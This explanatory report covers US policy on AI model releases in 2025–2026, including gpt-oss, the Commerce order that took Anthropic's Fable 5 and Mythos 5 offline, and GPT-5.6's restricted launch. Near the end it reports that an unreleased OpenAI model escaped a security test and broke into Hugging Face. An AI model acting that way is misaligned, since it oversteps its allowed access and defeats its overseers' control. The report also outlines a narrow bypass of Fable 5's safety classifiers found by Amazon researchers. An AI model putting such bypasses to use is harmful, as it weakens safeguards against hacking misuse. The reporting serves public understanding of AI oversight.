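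He didn't ask for funding for open models or say that OpenAI would release one. He wrote that export controls on model weights, "if any", should balance protecting American technology against spreading it abroad. He wanted to keep the three groups of countries in Biden's export rule, which Trump had not yet abandoned, but move more countries into the most trusted group. He suggested that the United States could require data centers in those countries to avoid Chinese models that created security risks or violated users' privacy. He described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", so this condition could also have removed a free competitor from many data centers.

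Lehane also used much of the submission to ask for protection from state laws such as California's vetoed SB 1047, the right to train on copyrighted material, and faster approval of AI tools for government use. He cited competition with China in support of nearly all of these requests, so it is hard to tell how much that competition influenced OpenAI's view of open weights.

In its submission, Meta called open-source models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and opposed export controls on them, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. The AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta and IBM founded, also opposed such controls and asked the government to prioritize open models in its own work.

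### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), supports open models because they can free startups from dependence on closed providers, help keep sensitive data private, and aid academic research. The administration also saw "geostrategic value" in American models becoming the global standard.

Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some in the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

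The plan imposes no duty to publish anything. It leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and says the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It recommends five steps:

| Step | Who would benefit most directly |
|---|---|
| Help create a market where buyers can rent computing power for short periods or reserve it at a set price | Startups and academics who can't afford long contracts |
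| Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models, data and software | Academic researchers |
| Build a permanent organization to run that program, the National AI Research Resource | Researchers and teachers |
| Publish a new plan for federal AI research | Recipients of federal research funds |
| Bring companies and others together to promote the use of open models | Small and medium-sized businesses |

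The passage doesn't specify any sum of money or offer a subsidy for training an open model. A lab like OpenAI already had long-term contracts for computing power, so the first three steps gave it little reason to publish weights. The last step could increase demand for open models, but businesses can use them without paying the developer.

Some money followed in August, when the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, to build models with published weights, data and code. The foundation's $75 million share was direct public support for open models, but the institute had been publishing such models since early 2024 and was not a frontier lab.

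### How OpenAI came to release gpt-oss

On March 31, 2025, less than three weeks after its submission to the White House, OpenAI announced plans to release an open-weight model. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025) reported that it would be OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 and that the company would consult developers about it. Altman promised additional safety work because others would modify the model after release, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years*.

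OpenAI delayed its open-weight model twice. In June, Altman attributed the first delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing" in the company's research, as Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reported. On July 11, a week before the new launch date, he announced that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. Once weights are out, he wrote, "they can’t be pulled back", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer*. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong Chinese open-weight model, the same day, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its own, but this is speculation.

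The safety explanation is at least consistent with what OpenAI did before publishing two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5. It fine-tuned the larger model to be dangerous, had three outside groups review the method, and adopted many of their recommendations.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's cheaper closed reasoning models, and could run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. The smaller one needed only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI used the Apache 2.0 license, which allows people to sell and modify the models. Llama's license requires services with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, a condition Altman had mocked in March.

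OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) disclosed far more than the GPT-4 report. It gives the number of layers, the number of weights (116.8 billion in the larger model) and the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train that model. Both models contain sections called experts. The larger has 128 in each layer and uses only four of them for each word or fragment of a word, which reduces the computation needed to run it.

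| Part | GPT-4 (2023) | DeepSeek R1 (2025) | gpt-oss (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Published | Published |
| Size and architecture | Withheld | Published | Published |
| Computing power | Withheld | Published | Published |
| Training data | Withheld | Described in part | Described in general terms |
| Training method | Withheld | Described in detail | Outlined |
| Test results | Published | Published | Published |

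OpenAI described the data for the first stage of training only as trillions of pieces of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It wrote that the reasoning stage used techniques similar to those for its closed model o3, whereas DeepSeek had given its formula and rewards for that stage.

According to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025), Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that OpenAI had built the models from publicly known components. OpenAI could therefore publish the architecture without revealing how its best models worked. Training the larger model would have cost roughly $4 million at a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour, yet Altman called the release the result of "billions of dollars of research". Most of that investment was in methods, which OpenAI still kept secret. Two days later, OpenAI launched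 GPT-5, a much more capable model, and withheld its weights.

### Why OpenAI released the models

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave customer demand as the reason. He said startups and developers wanted to fine-tune models, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). A bank that won't send its records to OpenAI wouldn't buy access to ChatGPT anyway, so OpenAI loses little revenue by giving it a free model, which may lead it to buy other services. Forrester analyst Rowan Curran made a similar point in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025), saying that an open model would let OpenAI handle a customer's whole project, including the parts that had to run on the customer's machines.

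Competition explains the timing better, since customers had wanted such control for years. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b* attributed OpenAI's decision to release open models to free rivals, beginning with R1, that performed nearly as well as paid models. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, predicted in April that OpenAI would release something big but not too big, because it could not afford to undercut its own products. The models OpenAI released in August fit that prediction.

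OpenAI expressed a wish for an American alternative to Chinese models in almost everything it published about the release. Altman said he was excited for the world to build on an open AI stack "created in the United States, based on democratic values". The aim may have been sincere, but it was also what the administration wanted to hear. OpenAI did not compare the models' scores with those of DeepSeek or Alibaba, which would have shown customers how good the American alternative was. It had earlier given China as a reason to stay closed, arguing that Chinese companies could use its technology to improve their own models. Rao said OpenAI was "talking out of both sides".

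Government use is a weaker explanation, because a lab can give an agency private copies of a closed model. Agencies that handle secrets often run software on networks isolated from the internet, so they can't use an ordinary AI service. Lehane had asked the White House to fund special models for such agencies and expected that they would need the weights on their own premises. But in January 2025, months before it released open weights, OpenAI had agreed to install one of its closed reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

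A developer can't later object to how an agency uses public weights, as it might with a private copy. Grogan argues that this makes open weights attractive to governments, and points to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over the company's usage policies. This is a good reason for an agency to want open weights, but it doesn't give a lab a good reason to publish them.

### Meta becomes more cautious

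Meta, by contrast, moved away from open models during 2025. In April it published the weights of two Llama 4 models, which many developers found disappointing, and held back the largest, Behemoth, which was still in training. In June it invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab. The New York Times reported on July 14 that the lab's leaders had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead.

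On July 30, a week after the Action Plan, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an essay that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He told investors the same day that Meta would keep sharing leading open models. He added that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. A year earlier he had argued that releasing models openly would not make Meta lose its advantage.

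Meta has continued to publish weights for specialized models, such as SAM 3, a November 2025 model that finds objects in images and video. It launched its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

### Whether official support caused any release

The Action Plan cannot have caused OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI announced the model almost four months before the White House published the plan. OpenAI had also scheduled the launch for June and then for mid-July, so it had not been waiting for the plan.

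OpenAI might still have expected official approval. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January, and Lehane's submission shows that OpenAI was paying close attention to what the new administration wanted. But Altman changed his mind days after DeepSeek's success, and he mentioned OpenAI's shrinking lead, not the government. The reasons the company gave in March were also mainly about customers. OpenAI used more political language at the launch, when doing so had no downside and could please officials.

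Other labs received the same encouragement but responded differently. Each lab's choice fits its commercial position better than it fits a common response to the government. Meta had lobbied for open models in March but became more cautious just after the government endorsed them. Anthropic kept its Claude models closed. Google had published Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models smaller than its main ones, in March, before the plan. Elon Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August, a month after the plan, but it had released an earlier Grok model in 2024, and Musk had already promised to open old versions as new ones replaced them.

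The government may have helped more by declining to restrict open weights than by praising them. A license requirement could have stopped the release of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had other motives for releasing. The Allen Institute is the most likely case of official support leading to releases, since public money paid for part of its work, though it had applied for the grant before the White House wrote the plan.

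The government was still favoring American open-weight models in December 2026, so it is unknown whether any lab would stop publishing weights if that encouragement ended.

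## April to June 2026, the order that took two Anthropic models offline

Less than eleven months after the White House endorsed open models, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two closed models. Both were successors to a model that Anthropic had voluntarily restricted.

### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with exceptional hacking ability. It could find software flaws that experts had missed, some for decades, and combine several into a working attack. Anthropic decided against a general release because of the large increase in capabilities, according to its report on the model's tests.

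Anthropic instead gave access to selected organizations so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the organizations included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

There is no sign that an official asked for the restriction. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was discussing the model's hacking ability with the government, so a private request is possible. But the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met White House officials on April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

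Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that some people saw the launch as a publicity stunt. Anthropic may have lacked the computing power for a general release, too. But it was giving up sales of its best model, and its safety report had described dangers that other companies' tests later confirmed in similar models.

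In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organizations to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve that many customers without slowing the government's own use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, was already using the model. The fear of misuse had some basis, because unauthorized users had gotten into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

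Anthropic expanded access anyway, though it consulted the government first. On June 2, it announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

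Anthropic cut off the company's access when the government asked. The White House says it had threatened export controls over the matter, while a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic acted without a threat. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic launched its next models.

### Early testing and Executive Order 14409

Alarm over Mythos also led the government to seek earlier access to other labs' models. On May 5, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The center had also renegotiated its existing partnerships. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar voluntary arrangements under Biden.

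According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part. The agreements did not let CAISI block a release, although the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) suggested that its reviews could affect how and when a model reached the public.

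On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). In section 3, he gave several agencies 60 days to set up a more formal process. They had to develop a classified benchmark to test models' hacking ability and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide whether each model qualified after consulting other officials.

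The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A lab could use it to ask whether its model was covered and to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The lab and the government would choose those partners together.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that these 30 days come before the release to partners, not to the public. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, limit how long partners can have the model to themselves, or explain when everyone else may use it. A lab that joined the framework could therefore wait much longer than 30 days for a general launch. The administration originally planned 90 days, and press reports said shortening the period was critical to winning over a skeptical industry.

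Trump also included a clause stating that nothing in section 3 authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models. The clause applied only to that section, so it didn't stop the Commerce Department from using its export powers, which came from a different law.

### How the Commerce Department stopped the models

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block potentially dangerous hacking work.

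Only a week before the launch, Anthropic had written that no developer it knew of, itself included, had built safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model with Mythos-level abilities. It now said it had built them. Its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for a wide range of dangerous tasks. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch date several times and that nobody had objected.

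Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and they told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other labs' models, according to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

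Digital Today reported that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and the administration decided the evidence was sufficient. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model voluntarily. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Amodei replied that the bypass was limited and not serious, and Bessent told him, "You’re making the wrong decision."

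At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. This type of letter is a confidential notice that a company now needs a license for a particular export. Anthropic would need a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties for disobeying.

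A foreign person here meant anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, and any company incorporated abroad. Under export rules, giving such a person controlled technology inside the United States also counts as an export, called a deemed export. The letter therefore covered a Canadian programmer working in Chicago and many of Anthropic's engineers. Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export was a separate legal question.

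Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and the order took effect immediately. If Anthropic had kept serving an American bank, for example, it could have broken the order whenever a foreign employee used Fable 5. By about 10 p.m. it had cut off both models for every customer. Its less capable models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

When Amodei called Lutnick that night and said the order effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). A US official told Axios that Lutnick was acting at Trump's direction. Before that account appeared, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had argued that the administration wanted to stop Americans from using Fable 5 too and chose export controls as a convenient tool.

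### The dispute over the flaw

Lutnick did not explain his specific security concern in the letter. Officials told Anthropic they feared people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and reach the hacking abilities of the underlying model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws.

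Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two weeks of investigation, gave a fuller account. Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 identify several flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

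Anthropic said it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, leaving a safety margin around the dangerous ones. In its view, Amazon's method had entered that margin without reaching anything dangerous. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, examined Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask. More than 100 security researchers also objected publicly to the ban, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

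If other models could do everything in Amazon's report, withdrawing Fable 5 because of it did little to hinder attackers. That is strong evidence that the bypass in the report added little risk. But officials also had to consider what a determined attacker might find next. The underlying model was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. The bypass unlocked only simple work, so it didn't show that the safeguards would fail on dangerous requests, but it was a reason to test them again.

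The government has published no evidence that anyone got that far. Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall a product over a narrow bypass, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible today, so a government that demanded it would have to ban every capable model.

### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended without agreement. It then trained a new classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's early changes as inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic said the final version blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

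On June 26, Lutnick relaxed the order by allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he lifted the license requirement for both models.

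| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to the evening of June 12 | The general public | Trusted Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to June 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to June 30 | No customers | Approved US organizations, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From July 1 | The general public worldwide | At first, the approved US organizations |

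Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 abroad, but it said it was still coordinating with the government before restoring access to other American and foreign partners. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use the model after the order ended.

In his June 30 letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release procedures for current and future models. Lutnick could impose the controls again if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also publicly promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a significant amount of computing power. Anthropic was already doing some of this work, but it had less freedom to refuse now that a new order was possible.

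Political pressure caused this withdrawal. Anthropic disabled the models within five hours of receiving the letter, cited the letter as its reason, and restored Fable 5 the day after Lutnick lifted the controls. OpenAI received no such order and kept selling GPT-5.5.

### Alarm, improvisation or retaliation

Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to forbid their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in early March the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The label barred defense contractors from using Anthropic's models in their government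 work. Anthropic challenged it in court.

Officials' comments in June suggest that the hostility persisted. One told Axios that "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" and that those who had wanted to give the company another chance now felt betrayed. Officials also resented Anthropic for consulting a security expert they regarded as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), though that complaint was unrelated to the model's safety.

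But the White House had spent the spring trying to repair the relationship. In April it was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's label and use Mythos, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The June warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors rather than its opponents in government. The administration also lifted the order after 18 days, once Anthropic had changed its safeguards, though it could have kept the order in place if it had wanted to damage the company. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to the order.

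The administration's explanation deserves more weight than its critics gave it. Officials argued that Anthropic had described its model as dangerous, launched it knowing that jailbreaks were possible, and then refused to pause when the government raised an alarm. After the disagreement over the Korean company, they also had some reason to doubt Anthropic's judgment about who should have access. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that if companies describe their products as weapons, a government will eventually believe them.

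Officials also told Axios that they had restricted only Anthropic because other models didn't exceed the level of hacking ability that Mythos had reached. They said any model at that level would need to go through the administration until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which one official thought might take a few weeks. In Executive Order 14409, Trump had given agencies 30 days, until July 2, to take urgent action on their computer security. The controls ended two days before that deadline, which fits the official's explanation but could be a coincidence.

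Other parts of the administration's account are less convincing. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, but the voluntary framework didn't exist yet, and the government had already tested Fable 5. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said that CAISI, not his bureau, did such assessments. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, either CAISI's experts disagreed with the officials who wanted the ban, or those officials were worried about something CAISI had not tested.

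Much of the episode looks improvised. Kessler acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter through the process used for license applications, but said the law did not require it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found it odd that Lutnick restricted foreigners everywhere by citing a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, noted that the administration favored selling advanced AI chips to China but was denying the best American models to Britain. Sources told Axios that officials had hastily used a blunt instrument because the technology was moving fast and communication was poor.

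Officials seem to have issued the order out of real but poorly supported alarm, and its extreme breadth seems to be the result of improvisation. The Pentagon dispute probably made them quicker to distrust Amodei and less willing to give him time. No direct evidence shows that they used the flaw as a pretext, but this is hard to rule out because the government has refused to publish its evidence.

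Some severe critics of the order accepted that the government needs a way to stop a dangerous model quickly. *The Once and Future Fable #3*, a detailed attack on the decision, supports an emergency power to take a model offline when officials have a good reason, but argues that asking a model to fix code was not a good reason. Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear, fair procedures based on technical facts.

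### The cost of refusing

Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and ordered it to do so only after it refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Other labs could infer that a request about a powerful model might become an order within hours.

Anthropic lost more by refusing than it would have lost in a short pause. Its customers went without its best models for over two weeks, and many of its engineers couldn't legally use them. The uncertainty came at an especially bad time, because Anthropic had confidentially applied to sell shares to the public earlier that month, after investors valued it at $965 billion. It also made the changes officials wanted in the end and promised closer cooperation on later models. But if Anthropic had agreed at once,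 it would have accepted that officials could remove a product based on evidence they had not fully shared.

Challenging the order in court was possible but risky. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, told Fortune that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic still complied and negotiated, and one of its customers sued. Even a lab that expected to win might not want to keep its best product offline during a lawsuit or risk criminal penalties by continuing to sell it.

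Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 and had told officials the launch date, but this cooperation did not protect it either. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage labs from being open with the government, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). But a lab that hid its test results would still be at risk, since Amazon found this bypass after the release.

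RUSI argues that labs are especially vulnerable when each negotiates alone without a common standard, because the government can press whichever company has the least room to refuse. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. By then OpenAI had agreed, at the government's request, to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6.

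## June to December 2026, the government asks OpenAI to limit a launch and sets up a review

While Anthropic was negotiating to bring Fable 5 back, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three closed models. Sol was the most capable, Terra was a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna was the cheapest. OpenAI had planned to make them widely available at once, but on June 26, 2026, it opened them to about 20 companies and said publicly that the government had asked it to limit the launch.

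### How the request came about

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and Sam Altman had held meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. On June 24 he discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had issued the order against Anthropic. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Quartz (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, was reviewing the models.

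Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. In April officials had opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos, but Anthropic's partners were already using that model.

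A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's results partly support the comparison. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into attacks, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't assemble a complete attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the top level on its scale of hacking risk.

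The case for limiting Terra was weaker. OpenAI described it as about as capable as GPT-5.5, which the public could already use, so releasing it might have added little risk. But OpenAI reported that all three new models became much better at hacking when they had more time to reason, so a comparison of general ability may understate the risk.

*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave officials the names of proposed customers and the government responded with feedback. Axios reported that OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected officials to approve each customer. OpenAI's announcement was milder, describing a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

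OpenAI accepted the limits as the best way to reach a general release within weeks. But it wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from customers, people defending computer systems, and partners abroad. Altman had told employees much the same in a memo.

During the preview, CAISI tested the models further while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and that night OpenAI announced the general launch, which took place on July 9.

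Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He supported government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick" and expected the next review to go more smoothly.

### Whether the request caused the limits

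The evidence that political pressure affected this launch is stronger than for any earlier OpenAI decision. The government made a specific request beforehand, and OpenAI said it was acting on that request. Altman wrote on launch day that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

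The delay probably went against OpenAI's commercial interests. Fable 5, a close competitor, was offline until July 1, which gave OpenAI an unusually good reason to launch widely right away. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was blaming officials for a delay that suited its business.

OpenAI also gave a safety reason for the phased release. It wrote that tests could not capture every way someone might use the model, and it planned two more weeks of testing by people. OpenAI might therefore have released GPT-5.6 in stages even without the government's request, but it would probably not have asked officials to approve its customers.

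Comparing OpenAI with other labs is of limited use. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6's general launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). But both were trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so officials may have had less reason to worry about their models. Anthropic's models were the most similar to OpenAI's, and Anthropic was under even heavier pressure.

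OpenAI's behavior after the pressure eased is clearer evidence. It made GPT-5.6 generally available two days after the reported go-ahead and 13 days after the preview began.

The government therefore delayed the general launch, influenced who could use the models first, and may have changed their safeguards. It did not cause OpenAI to keep the weights secret. OpenAI had withheld the weights of its leading models since GPT-3 in 2020, and the open launch Altman had planned would have offered the models only as a service.

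### Who chooses the early users

In mid-July CNBC reported that officials were taking similar control over later launches. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was now dictating who got access, according to a repost of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One person said labs would need explicit government approval for their partners. Labs had previously chosen the first users of their most powerful models themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar program called Daybreak.

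That week the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to help the government and companies find and fix software flaws. A source told CNBC that the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models.

A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The White House had already told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" for GPT-5.6 and that any testing was voluntary.

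Government records described in October support CNBC's account of the early users. In response to a lawsuit, the cyber director's office listed 28 records, nearly all emails to AI labs, about trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest is from June 25, the day before OpenAI's preview. The government said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the office, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary of the list.

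This matches OpenAI's description of labs proposing names and officials responding. It doesn't show how often officials rejected a name, or whether they ever added one. The White House could truthfully say it had not issued a permit for any launch, but a lab that needs clearance for its first customers doesn't decide the scope of its release alone.

### What the August framework covers

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline in President Trump's June executive order. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials reviewed the text with staff from those companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

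The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The public knows some of its contents because people briefed on it spoke to Axios and other news outlets.

| Subject | What people briefed on it reported | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | What counts as state of the art or a national security risk |
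| Government access | Up to 30 days before release, with a model as close to launch-ready as possible | What happens if officials find a serious problem |
| Security | Storage in high-security environments, detailed access logs, and limits on employees' access | How far a lab's own staff could keep using the model |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | How they settle disagreements |
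| Early users | "Trusted partners" | Who qualifies, including whether foreign governments can |

The score a model must reach on the classified hacking test to fall under the framework is also secret, though officials can share it with developers when they consider it appropriate. A lab may therefore learn that its model is covered, but outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike.

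The limits on employees' access could matter even if a lab never launches the model. Nolan interpreted them as restricting a lab's own staff during the review. In July an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, and a list of approved customers would not have prevented the break-in. Secure storage and access logs might help prevent another, but a 30-day review just before launch would miss most of the time a lab spends developing and testing a model.

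The framework excludes open models and says nothing in it should restrict them after release. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The Daily Signal (2026) reported that officials told companies the framework might include open models later.

In practice, the exemption matters mostly to American developers, because Chinese labs were unlikely to volunteer for a US government review. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to two Chinese models.

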